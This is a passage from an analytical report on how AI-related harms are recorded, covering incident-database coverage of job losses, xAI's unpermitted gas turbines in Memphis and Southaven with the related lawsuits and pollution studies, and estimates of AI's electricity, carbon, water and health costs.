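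The newest entries in the OECD's monitor show the difference. Of 17 that the OECD dated 4 or 5 December 2026, its software labelled 11 as hazards and six as incidents. (Two of the hazards described the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.) One hazard was Bill Gates's warning to the US Congress that AI could eliminate many jobs and make large cyberattacks more likely. In one incident, a seller of traditional dress fabric in Ho Chi Minh City used ChatGPT and other tools to copy and alter a designer's patterns. That case involved a named designer, copies already on sale and a prosecution. Gates's warning concerned far more people, but he identified nobody who had lost a job to AI.

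Two days of entries are a small sample, and the proportion of hazards is lower over a longer period. Earlier in 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found that 5,312 of the monitor's 14,530 entries (37%) were hazards.

Many of the monitor's entries concern work. Surfshark found that the monitor's software listed workers among the people affected in more than 700 of the 3,200 entries for the first nine months of 2025, or over a fifth. But that total includes hazards, protests and corporate plans, and creative workers appear in it more often than their share of the workforce would suggest.

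The AI Incident Database, which applies a stricter test, has far fewer such cases. Of the 148 incidents it added between May and July, it classed five (3%) as economic, employment, pricing or profiling harms (AI Incident Database, 2026). The five included layoffs and the scoring of job applicants, but also disputes over rents and prices, so fewer than five concerned work. By comparison, Voice&Data (2026) reported an analysis in which 179 of the 346 incidents recorded for 2025 involved deepfakes.

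The evidence suggests that there is plenty of discussion of AI's harm to jobs but few documented cases. Environmental harm had little of either, at least until late 2024. The premise that the news rarely reports slow harms is therefore wrong about employment as a topic, though roughly right about cases in which someone has traced particular people's losses to an AI system.

Documented cases may be rare because there has been little harm. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, which draws on 2026 surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries, found no sign of widespread job displacement. Few firms said AI had played a major role in reducing their headcount, though many workers were worried about their jobs. If journalists were reporting a widespread fear that had mostly not come true, we would expect frequent stories but few documented cases.

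We would expect the same pattern if jobs were lost because employers never advertised vacancies, since that leaves no one for a reporter to interview. The survey partly addresses this concern, since it covered hiring as well as headcount, and it found a larger risk for people early in their careers. Its main findings are about jobs and job security, so they are little help in judging whether the remaining jobs have become worse paid or more closely monitored.

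### Gaps by language, region and company

Both studies of risk coverage used only articles in English. In India and South Africa, this leaves out widely read newspapers in other languages, and probably much of the local reporting on workers who do not speak English. Allaham and colleagues retrieved only 17.5% of the articles they had identified in the six countries, partly because of paywalls. Financial newspapers often charge for access and write a lot about labour markets, so the sample may understate economic coverage.

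Database editors acknowledge that press coverage shapes what they record. In its roundup for February to April, the AI Incident Database (2026) wrote that deepfake scams "remain prominent in reporting and are therefore reflected in our ingestion trends". It also stressed the value of reporting in other languages, because scammers often reuse the same method in different places, each time using a person or institution that local people trust.

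The database can also influence the news. Its previous roundup described deepfake fraud as a default business model, and *The Guardian* reported on that analysis in February 2026. If such articles prompt other journalists to look for deepfake fraud, the database will receive more reports of it. Nobody has shown that this has happened on any scale, but a similar feedback loop is unlikely to start for wage cuts, because the database contains so few reports of them.

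In Surfshark's count, the United States had 225 of the cases involving workers, China had 49 and India had 30, although India has about four times as many people as the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in harm, because American companies adopted AI early and make many of the leading systems. But Galtung and Ruge expected news to favour powerful countries and well-known people, so they would have predicted a gap even without such differences.

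Large companies also attract more attention, and five of them dominate the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to SEC-registered firms. If a translation agency replaced three of its ten employees with software, even a local paper might not report it. But the focus on large employers is partly justified, because the OECD's survey found that AI seems to pose a greater risk to their workers than to those in smaller firms.

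Companies hold records that could fill some of these gaps. According to НРАТ's *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary of the OECD's media study by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, large AI companies track incidents and share some information, but keep most of it confidential. Court decisions and news reports therefore give only a partial view. The OECD says that its monitor probably captures only some incidents worldwide, and that it does not independently verify the articles.

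Two efforts aim to improve the data. TIME reported that Mylius, who built the first MIT tracker, was working with the AI Incident Database and others to adapt methods from disease surveillance for interpreting noisy media reports. The OECD is developing a form through which anyone can submit an incident, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. The form might collect reports from people such as translators whose rates have been cut, if they know it exists. Court rulings will mostly add cases that already have a claimant, a defendant and a date.

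## Gas turbines at xAI's data centres in Memphis and Southaven

The gas turbines at xAI's data centres are a slow harm that did enter the incident databases. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develops the chatbot Grok and is now part of SpaceX. Since 2024, xAI has burned natural gas to power two data centres near the Tennessee-Mississippi border, and most of the turbines have had no air permit.

### The Memphis turbines

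On 5 June 2024 news broke that xAI would build a supercomputer called Colossus at a former Electrolux factory in South Memphis. TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (2025) describes what followed. The local utility could supply 50 megawatts (MW) that August, about a third of what xAI wanted, so the company brought in 35 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 421 MW. According to the manufacturers' data, the turbines could emit between 1,200 and 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than Memphis airport emits. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles.

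The county health department held that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was responsible for temporary turbines, and that xAI could keep them for up to a year. In April 2025 the mayor of Memphis said only 15 were in use, as a backup. Environmental groups then took thermal images in which 33 of the 35 turbines were hot. That summer the department granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines with pollution controls. xAI's local representative had promised "the lowest-emitting facility in the country", and the company later said it had replaced the temporary units.

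The city also expected to gain from the project. Officials projected at least $25 million a year in property taxes, and the mayor proposed to spend a quarter of xAI's share within five miles of its data centres. xAI began work on an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater for cooling, which would spare the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water.

### Southaven and the permit dispute

The second data centre, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but its turbines are about 1.5 km away in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI it would not need permits for them. The regulator considered the turbines mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay less than 12 months. The first arrived in August. xAI started with 18 and had 57 by June 2026, according to court filings described in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military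 Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). By August 2026 there were 69.

In January 2026 the EPA took the position, contrary to Mississippi's, that companies need air permits for such turbines even if they are portable or temporary. The OECD's *EPA Rules xAI Illegally Powered AI Data Centers, Causing Pollution in Memphis* describes this as a finding that xAI had acted illegally, but the EPA had issued a general rule about turbines, not a judgment against xAI. Mississippi did not change its position, and xAI kept adding turbines. According to Canary Media's *Elon Musk's xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*, the state regulator replied that it was "evaluating the situation" and would tell xAI when it had to stop.

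In March 2026 the state approved 41 permanent turbines for the same site. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, appealed. The permit requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR), a system that uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. But xAI was slow to build the permanent plant and kept running the temporary units, most of which have no SCR.

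xAI has since committed to removing all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027, according to the OECD's *SpaceXAI Data Centers Cause Environmental Harm Through Unpermitted Gas Turbines*. That would be almost two years after the first ones arrived. A company can apparently run a "temporary" power plant for that long without keeping any single turbine for more than 12 months, provided it removes the oldest ones first.

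### The lawsuit

The civil rights organisation NAACP gave notice in June 2025 that it intended to sue over the Memphis turbines, as Sainz (2025) reported in *Elon Musk is spending billions on an enormous supercomputer facility in Memphis*. On 14 April 2026 it filed a lawsuit about the Southaven turbines under the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, which lets private groups sue polluters. According to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, the NAACP alleged that xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech had installed at least 27 turbines without permits and that these could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The NAACP asked the court to order pollution controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

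On 15 June the US Justice Department asked to join the case and end it. The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* quotes the department's argument that the suit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" because the armed forces use Grok. In October xAI told an appeals court that the military was relying on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict.

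So far neither the government nor xAI has stopped the case. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the government take part but held that it could not dismiss the suit on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it has that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). On 30 October the judge rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She accepted that the Mississippi regulator had told xAI its view of the rules, but held that this view did not bind the court and that the turbines are not "mobile sources".

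That ruling badly weakens xAI's defence, but as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out, it does not settle whether the company broke the law. That question was still open in November. Some residents have brought a separate proposed class action over the noise, which they say has lowered the value of their homes (Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*).

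### What researchers measured in Memphis

In 2025 TIME asked Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, to compare satellite readings of nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, from before and after June 2024. After adjusting for weather, they found that the average level in South Memphis had risen by 3%. Peak levels had risen by 79% immediately around the data centre and by 9% in Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood a few miles away.

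Peaks matter because high concentrations can aggravate asthma. But the 79% increase is based on comparing the highest hourly value in one period with the highest in another, and a few unusual hours can change a maximum a lot. Fu and Sun thought the increase probably reflected both xAI's turbines and the neighbouring Allen power plant, which was also running more. Traffic may have contributed too. These causes are hard to separate because the Allen plant's owner had allocated xAI 150 MW, about 13% of the plant's capacity, so some of the plant's extra pollution may also have come from powering Colossus.

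The evidence that the air was safe was also weak. The city commissioned tests at three locations over two 12-hour periods and found no danger, but the monitors did not measure ozone, the main component of smog. Chunrong Jia of the University of Memphis modelled the emissions at the mayor's request and found no threat to air quality. His result holds only if xAI's figures are accurate, as The Daily Memphian noted in *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality if company's claims are true*. He took those figures from an application for 15 turbines, fewer than half the number that environmental groups had photographed running.

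The Memphis turbines may have caused periods of high pollution near the site, but average pollution barely changed, and nobody has clearly separated xAI's contribution from other sources.

### What researchers measured in Southaven

The evidence from Southaven is far stronger. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used measurements from two satellites of nitrogen dioxide in the column of air below them. It compared areas within 5 km of the turbines with similar areas 10 to 20 km away, and matched each 2026 reading with readings at the same hour and date in the two previous years. Between April and July 2026, the gap between the near and far areas grew by about 49% of the earlier average near the site.

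Several checks tie this increase to the turbines:

- It was the most anomalous among 656 urban locations across the United States in any year since 2020.
- It grew as xAI added turbines without SCR, and it spread downwind.
- There was no significant change in 2025, when construction had begun but no turbines had arrived.
- Two nearby power plants would have needed to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce it.

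The last check removes the kind of doubt that applied to the Memphis results. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) also found that nitrogen dioxide had risen by half, in this case within 10 km of the site. The study used one of the same satellites, so its confirmation is only partly independent.

About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. Two thirds of them live in Tennessee, and 76% are Black. The nearest recently active official monitors are 25 and 28 km away, outside the affected area. Their distance matters because satellite measurements cover a whole column of air and cannot show what people at ground level breathed, or whether it exceeded legal limits.

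Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, with damages of about $49 million. They calculated emissions from the number and type of turbines, then used an air-quality model to track the fine particles that form as the gases drift. With a newer estimate of how deadly such particles are, the death toll rises to about 8.5 a year. Neither estimate of deaths includes the effects of asthma, ozone or the particles the turbines emit directly.

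The largest uncertainty is how much the turbines emit. Qiang and colleagues estimated an average of 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour from April to July. Gauld and colleagues used the satellite images to estimate 870 kg an hour for the period after February, about 19 times the rate implied by the permit for the 41 permanent turbines. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher estimate would mean about 18 deaths a year instead of 4.4.

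Both estimates are open to doubt. Gauld and colleagues multiplied their raw result of 489 kg by 1.78 because their method had underestimated emissions at seven power plants where emissions were known. The correction is reasonable, but most of those plants were away from cities, and even the uncorrected figure is more than double the lower estimate. Qiang and colleagues' estimate depends on assumptions about how the turbines perform, but they checked the total against gas deliveries to the site, which implied between 181 and 309 kg an hour in late summer. If 870 kg is right, the turbines probably emit much more than similar models did in tests elsewhere.

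### How much of the pollution comes from AI

xAI installed the turbines to power a data centre for AI, so in one sense AI accounts for all of the pollution. But the but-for test depends on what xAI would have done instead. Turbines without SCR produced 98% of the fleet's nitrogen oxides, at about 0.46 kg per megawatt-hour of electricity. Qiang and colleagues estimate that extra power from the regional grid would have produced about 0.18 kg, and turbines with SCR about 0.04 kg. With SCR on every turbine, xAI could have trained the same models with less than a tenth of this pollution.

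Southaven has a power plant because AI needs electricity, but most of the harm comes from the decision to run it without pollution controls. The "temporary" label made that decision cheaper. Over 30 years, selective catalytic reduction (SCR) on a new turbine would prevent damage worth about one and a half times its cost, but over a single short stay at one site it costs more than the damage it prevents. The company that leases out the turbines spreads their cost over 25 years in its accounts, which indicates that it expects to use them for much longer than one stay.

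Qiang and colleagues estimate that 82% of the deaths occur outside Mississippi, the state that approved the turbines. This also weakens the incentive to install controls. These deaths are an externality, a harm to people outside the transaction that causes it.

### One harm, nine entries

The AI Incident Database has one entry for each site. *Incident 1144* covers Memphis and has nine reports. It is dated 5 June 2024, the day of the announcement rather than the day people were first exposed to the exhaust. The description lists 33 turbines running "despite a permit for only 15", which understates the problem because the county did not grant that permit until the summer of 2025.

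The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1677* covers Southaven from 1 August 2025. Three of its five reports are legal or government documents: the NAACP's notice and complaint, and the Justice Department's announcement. The description includes the Mississippi regulator's view that xAI needed no permits. Only the Memphis entry has an MIT classification (6.6, environmental harm), so the database's counts by type of risk omit Southaven, the larger power plant.

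The OECD's monitor has at least seven entries for the same turbines. The earliest, *Elon Musk's xAI Faces Environmental Backlash Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*, dates from August 2024. Others followed in February, April and July 2025 and in January and April 2026, and another appeared after the number of turbines had reached 69. Most coincide with news such as the EPA's rule or the NAACP's lawsuit.

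The entries repeat because the OECD sets a four-day limit on adding articles to an event. The software's check for matching events sometimes overcomes this limit, as in the April 2025 entry, which combines articles from 9 to 28 April, but it did not link the entries about the turbines from different months. Someone counting the entries would conclude that xAI had polluted the area seven times, when it had done so more or less continuously.

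### Whether a power supply is part of an AI system

The OECD's software also labelled articles within a single entry inconsistently. The February 2025 entry, *xAI's 'Colossus' Supercomputer Fuels Health and Environmental Concerns*, contains nine articles. The software labelled six as incidents, one as a hazard and two as "complementary information", a label for background about AI that describes neither an incident nor a hazard. The entry as a whole therefore counts as an incident.

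The software gave different labels to articles that reported the same facts. It labelled Yahoo Finance's version an incident, but labelled a Spanish article whose headline is a direct translation of Yahoo's as complementary information. The same thing happened in the OECD's entry for April 2025, *Elon Musk's xAI Facility Criticized for Polluting Memphis*, where the software labelled 25 of 34 articles as incidents, four as hazards and five as complementary information. It labelled a Reuters story published on 9 April a hazard, but labelled the same story an incident when *U.S. News & World Report* carried it under the same headline that day.

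The hazard labels mostly reflect doubt about whether anyone had been harmed yet, and the complementary labels mostly reflect doubt about whether the harm was related to AI. One of the software's explanations was that the emissions were "about the energy source, not the AI system's outputs or decisions". In July 2025, its explanation for the OECD's *xAI Data Center's Methane Turbines Cause Pollution and Health Harm in Memphis* gave the opposite conclusion, on the grounds that the turbines were "integral to running the AI systems".

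The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A gas turbine does not do this, so it is not part of an AI system in this sense. The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists "methane gas turbines" among the AI systems implicated in both of its entries on these data centres, which is hard to defend if "system" is read literally.

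The pollution can count as harm from AI even if the turbines are not part of the AI system. Under the OECD's definition, an incident occurs when the development or use of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. Training Grok takes electricity, and xAI polluted the air by generating that electricity on site. The software applied the definition this way in the OECD's *NAACP Sues xAI Over Illegal Gas Turbine Use for AI Data Center*, counting the harm even though no AI system had malfunctioned.

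The objection is that "indirectly" has no obvious limit. If it covers the turbines, it could also cover the wells that supply their gas and the factories that made the chips. The turbines would pollute the air just as much if they powered a steel mill.

Incident databases could reasonably include harms only where the link to one AI system is specific. The Southaven turbines serve a single company's AI data centre, so there is little doubt about whose demand they meet. Power from a shared grid is much harder to assign to a particular user. This rule would include the Southaven case without including every power station, and it would not require classifying turbines as AI systems.

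### Why this harm entered the record

The turbines entered the databases through news coverage and legal documents rather than pollution measurements. The first OECD entry appeared two years before Gauld and colleagues published their measurements, and Southaven had no official monitor close enough to detect the change in air quality. Journalists and editors could report a famous owner, an address, a number of turbines that anyone with a thermal camera could check, and a dispute over whether xAI needed a permit. Residents spoke at public hearings, and the NAACP's lawyers produced a dated notice and complaint. If xAI had held a valid permit, the same turbines would have caused just as much pollution, but journalists would have had much less to report.

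The entries also cover only the victims who could be found, the people of South Memphis and Southaven, who live with the noise and the highest nitrogen dioxide levels. In the model that Qiang and colleagues used, half of the estimated deaths occur more than about 150 km away, because the fine particles take hours to form. Nobody can identify those people, and neither they nor their doctors would have reason to suspect a data centre in Memphis.

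## Electricity, carbon, water and household bills

Most data centres draw power from a grid shared with homes and factories, rather than from a power plant of their own like the one in Southaven. Nobody publishes measurements of the share that goes to AI, so researchers have to estimate it. Their figures for carbon, water, illness and bills all depend on the accuracy of that estimate.

### Two ways to estimate electricity use

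A bottom-up estimate starts with the hardware. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, made one for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Their model has four steps:

1. Count the machines. Market researchers sell data on how many servers and AI chips manufacturers ship. If an AI server lasts five years on average, the shipments show how many are running in a given year.
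2. Estimate each server's average power, which is well below the maximum on its specification sheet. Smith and colleagues assume that servers training AI models run at 80% of their capacity on average. By 2030, servers that answer users' requests run at only 20%, because companies need enough machines for the busiest hour.
3. Add the equipment that stores and moves data.
4. Multiply by the building's overhead for cooling and power losses. In 2024 the average American data centre used 1.45 units of electricity for every unit that reached the computers. For those housing AI equipment, the figure was about 1.15.

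Suppose an AI server draws 8 kilowatts (kW) when busy and 2 kW when idle, and is busy a fifth of the time (invented figures). Its average draw is 3.2 kW, or about 3.7 kW with cooling, so it uses about 32,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. Half of that is used while the server is idle. If it drew 5 kW when idle instead of 2 kW, the total would rise by 75%.

Little measured data exists on idle power in commercial AI data centres. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20% of its maximum power, but some industry experts told them the true figure could be 50%. Their forecast for 2030 rises by a fifth if idle power and use are both moderately higher.

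The central estimate is that American data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) in 2024, 4.7% of the country's electricity. The central projection for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, with a range from 521 to 843 TWh.

To make a top-down estimate, researchers start with the totals that companies or grid operators report and try to work out AI's share. De Vries-Gao (2025), in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, reviewed the environmental reporting of 11 large technology companies and found that none gave a figure for AI alone. Amazon did not disclose its total electricity use, and ByteDance and CoreWeave published no environmental reports.

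Another approach falls between the two. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, took the power capacity of about 2,800 American data centres from a commercial database and assumed that they used 55% of it. This gave about 250 TWh for 2025, but a fifth of that is cryptocurrency mining, which Smith and colleagues leave out. Without mining, the total is about 200 TWh, compared with the roughly 234 TWh that Smith and colleagues' growth rate implies for the same year.

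Global figures usually come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, up 17% in a year, and forecasts that they will use 950 TWh in 2030. The 2025 figure is about 1.7% of world electricity use, which was 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*.

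The two forecasts for 2030 are hard to reconcile. If Smith and colleagues are right about the United States and the IEA is right about the world, American data centres will use more than two thirds of the electricity consumed by data centres worldwide, although the country had only about 45% of capacity in 2024. In 2025, the IEA forecast about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030. Both models are bottom-up, and Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about chip shipments. Those assumptions change quickly. Between successive editions of one market-research dataset, the number of AI chips expected in 2030 fell by as much as half, while expected revenue rose, because each chip had become more powerful and more expensive.

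AI's share of data centres' electricity use is even less certain. The IEA put it at 15% in 2024. De Vries-Gao estimated that AI systems were drawing 9.4 gigawatts (GW) at the end of that year, about 20% of the total, and could reach 23 GW by the end of 2025. That would be roughly 40% of the IEA's figure for data centres' average demand in 2025. But eWeek's *AI Data Centers’ Environmental Footprint Goes Beyond Energy Use* relays another estimate of about 20%. It is clearer that AI's electricity use is rising, since the IEA found that use in data centres built for AI grew by 50% in 2025. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to use 55% of American data centres' electricity by 2030, or a little over 60% including the servers' cooling.

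### From one query to a year of carbon

In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water, and emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. The electricity figure includes cooling and idle machines. The table converts this electricity figure into a yearly total. The numbers of users and prompts are invented, and the carbon intensity is the average that de Vries-Gao derived from the IEA's figures for data centres worldwide in 2024.

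| Step | Assumption | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1 billion people send 10 text prompts a day | 3.65 trillion prompts a year |
| Electricity | 0.24 Wh per prompt | 0.88 TWh a year |
| Carbon | 396 grams of CO2 per kWh | 0.35 million tonnes a year |

The total leaves out training the model, making the chips, and running the users' phones and laptops. Each person's share is 350 grams of carbon dioxide a year, about what a typical petrol car emits in two kilometres.

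De Vries-Gao's estimate for all AI in 2025 is roughly 100 to 200 times as high, at 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes. He multiplied AI's power demand by the hours in a year and by the same 396 grams per kWh. The lower figure is based on demand staying at its end-of-2024 level, and the upper one on demand of 23 GW all year. If demand rose steadily from the first level to the second, emissions would be about 56 million tonnes, slightly more than New York City emits in a year.

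Both calculations can be right because simple text prompts are only a small part of what AI data centres handle. They also train models, rank social media posts and generate video. The IEA says generating video, long reasoning and agentic tasks (in which a model carries out many steps on its own) can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text prompt.

A median is also a poor guide to a total. Suppose that 2% of the prompts in the table were agentic tasks that used 1,000 times as much electricity as the rest. The median would still be 0.24 Wh, but yearly electricity use would rise from 0.88 to about 18 TWh and carbon emissions to about 7.3 million tonnes. Google's figure is therefore good evidence that an ordinary chatbot question does little harm to the climate, but it is of almost no use for estimating the footprint of AI as a whole, which requires the mean and the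 number of prompts.

In July 2025, the French developer Mistral estimated that a 400-token answer from its assistant, about a page of text, caused 1.14 grams of emissions and used 45 millilitres of water. That is 38 times Google's carbon figure and more than 170 times its water figure. The two estimates differ in model, answer length and scope. Mistral's life-cycle analysis covers more of the supply chain, while Google's water figure includes only what its data centres use on site.

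### Why estimates for the same year differ

Much of the disagreement about carbon depends on which power stations a researcher assigns to a data centre. Google calculated its 0.03 grams with the market-based method, which credits a company for the clean electricity it contracts to buy, even if the power reaching its computers comes from a gas plant. The location-based method uses the actual mix on the local grid. De Vries-Gao found that Google's location-based emissions were about 350 grams per kWh in 2024. At that rate, the same electricity for the median prompt causes about 0.08 grams of emissions, nearly three times the published figure.

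Location-based estimates also vary. De Vries-Gao describes a study by Guidi and colleagues that attributed 106 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to about 193 TWh of electricity used by American data centres in 2023 and 2024. At the IEA's average carbon intensity for the American grid, the same electricity would have produced about 62 million tonnes. He doubts the higher figure because the study did not explain why data centres' power had become so much dirtier.

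Researchers must also choose between average and marginal emissions. If a grid gets half its power from nuclear plants, which emit almost nothing, and half from gas plants that emit 400 grams per kWh, the average is 200 grams. But if the nuclear plants already run at full output, the gas plants have to supply any new data centre, and each extra kWh causes 400 grams. The average can be used to assign data centres a share of existing pollution, but the marginal figure comes closer to the but-for test because it measures emissions that would not have happened without the data centres.

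Even the marginal figure applies only to the short term. Over ten years, a large new customer may lead to a new wind farm or gas plant, or keep an old coal plant open, and the effect on emissions depends on which of these happens. Most national estimates use averages because averages require much less information.

Estimates of water use differ even more. Data centres consume water directly when they evaporate it for cooling, and indirectly when the power stations that supply them do the same. The IEA estimated that data centres worldwide consumed 560 billion litres in 2023, of which 140 billion was direct, 373 billion indirect and the rest was used to make hardware. The indirect figure works out at about one litre per kWh of electricity used.

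De Vries-Gao argues that the IEA's estimate of data centres' indirect water use is too low. Meta, the only company in his sample that discloses indirect use, reported 72 billion litres for 2024, about 23 times its direct use and nearly four litres per kWh. He matched the American data centres of Meta, Apple and Google to their local grids and calculated an average of 3.4 litres per kWh. Applied worldwide, that average would raise the estimate of indirect use in 2023 from 373 billion to about 1,225 billion litres. An earlier Berkeley Lab report put indirect use in the United States alone at 800 billion litres, more than the IEA's total for the world.

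The location of a data centre can affect its water use more than its cooling method does. In de Vries-Gao's data, generating a kWh consumes 12 litres of water on the grid that supplies one Apple site in North Carolina, compared with 0.7 litres on the grid that supplies Meta's site in Fort Worth, Texas. The highest figures probably reflect evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. It is debatable whether to attribute that water to data centres, because the reservoirs would lose the same amount without them.

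De Vries-Gao estimates the global water footprint of AI alone at between 312.5 and 764.6 billion litres in 2025, about 90% of it indirect. *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) puts the yearly water footprint of AI servers in the United States at between 731 and 1,125 billion litres for 2024 to 2030. The lowest US figure is close to de Vries-Gao's highest for the world, though the US estimate also covers later years, when AI will use much more power.

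De Vries-Gao compares his range with the 446 billion litres of bottled water that people drink each year. This makes the amount sound larger than it is, because bottled water is a tiny part of human water use. The world withdraws about 4,000 trillion litres of fresh water a year, mostly for farming, and the top of his range for AI is about 0.02% of that. For a town, the more relevant comparison is with its own water supply. Siddik and colleagues found in 2021 that a fifth of American data centres' direct water footprint came from areas with moderate to high water stress.

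### How large the footprint is

AI's share of world emissions is also small. Energy use worldwide produces about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so de Vries-Gao's range for AI is 0.1% to 0.2% of that total. The IEA expects emissions from all data centres to reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, roughly double the 2024 level, which would be about 2% of emissions from electricity. In the United States, where the growth is fastest, the forecasts that Smith and colleagues use imply that data centres will account for a third of the increase in electricity demand between 2024 and 2030.

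According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently been falling at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now.

So far, growth in use has outpaced the savings. Data centres' electricity use rose by 17% in the same year that efficiency improved so much, because more people used AI and they used it for heavier tasks. Smith and colleagues expect this to continue through 2030. A forecast that held today's energy per task constant would be far too high, but efficiency gains have not flattened demand in any year since ChatGPT appeared.

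The most optimistic argument is that AI will save more energy elsewhere than it uses. For example, it can help factories adjust their processes or grid operators send more power through existing lines. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the world's final energy consumption. That saving is nearly four times the electricity it expects all data centres to use in 2030.

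These potential savings depend on companies and governments removing barriers such as a shortage of digital skills. The IEA concludes that the energy sector is not yet taking full advantage of AI. It also estimates that economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which could cancel out all of the savings.

A small program that controls a building's heating may save a lot of energy and need little computing. Its savings are a benefit of AI, but they do not causally offset a video generator's emissions, since a company could run the heating program without building the video generator.

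### Modelled health costs

Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a power station emits it, but fine particles and the gases that form them mostly harm people downwind. Emissions that look small worldwide can therefore still burden particular places.

Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimated this burden for the United States in *Health-Informed Computing*. They first released the paper in December 2024 as *The Unpaid Toll* and have since revised it heavily. They divide the country into 14 grid regions and calculate data centres' share of each region's electricity use. If the share is 5%, they remove 5% of the emissions from every power plant in the region. They then use an EPA screening model to estimate how much cleaner the air would be in each county, how many deaths and illnesses this would prevent, and what preventing them is worth in dollars. They add a smaller amount for data centres'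 backup diesel generators.

The estimated toll for 2023 is 433 deaths and a health cost of $6.7 billion, or about $47 per household. That cost was 1.3% of the health cost of burning fuel in American power stations, factories, buildings and homes. The projected cost for 2028 is between $11.7 billion and $20.9 billion, depending on how fast data centres grow, with about 1,260 deaths in the high case. These figures cover all data centres, not only those that run AI.

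The cost per household in the worst-affected county was about seven times the national average. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants help supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

Muller's estimate of the damage from air pollution in 2025 is lower, at $4.6 billion, even though he assumes much higher electricity use. Per unit of electricity, his figure is about half that of Han and colleagues. He used a different air-quality model, counted only deaths, and put a lower value on each one. His approach to emissions is probably more accurate because his data on sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides came from 2025, whereas the EPA's model uses projections based on the regulations in force in May 2018. But leaving out illness makes his total somewhat too low.

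Muller adds $20 billion for damage to the climate, which brings the total to $24.6 billion. The climate figure depends heavily on the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the harm that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does over the centuries it stays in the air. He uses $190 a tonne. With an earlier official value of about $50, the total falls to $9.9 billion.

Muller attributes $3.7 billion of the damage to AI by applying the IEA's 15% share, and less than $0.7 billion of that comes from air pollution. The 15% share is for 2024, so it is probably too low for 2025. At 40%, AI's share of the damage would be almost $10 billion. Muller points out that even a small boost to the economy would be worth far more than the damage. If AI raised American output by 0.5%, AI's share of the damage would be 2.4% of the gain. This is a good argument against the view that AI's pollution outweighs its benefits,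 but a household in West Virginia breathes the particles whether or not it shares in the gain.

The researcher David Mytton made three main objections to the first version of *The Unpaid Toll* in *Overestimating data center public health costs*, the best-known criticism of the paper.

Mytton argued that the paper overstated the use of diesel generators about thirtyfold. The paper assumed that generators emit 10% of what their permits allow, and Mytton took this to mean that they run for 10% of the year, or 36 days. But permits set limits far below what a generator would emit if it ran all year. Han and colleagues now cite a state report that data centres in Virginia emitted about 7% of their permitted amounts in 2023. Using 7% instead of 10% would lower the total national cost by about 2%, because nearly all of it comes from power stations.

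Mytton's criticism of the growth forecast was stronger. The first version of the paper used a consultancy's "medium" scenario without explaining the choice. The revised paper uses Berkeley Lab's range of 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. Berkeley Lab's newer central estimate for that year is 464 TWh, so the widely quoted figure of more than $20 billion now looks like a high-end scenario. Mytton's remaining objection was that the paper assumed AI chips always draw their maximum power, but this concerned an example about training one model and does not affect the national totals.

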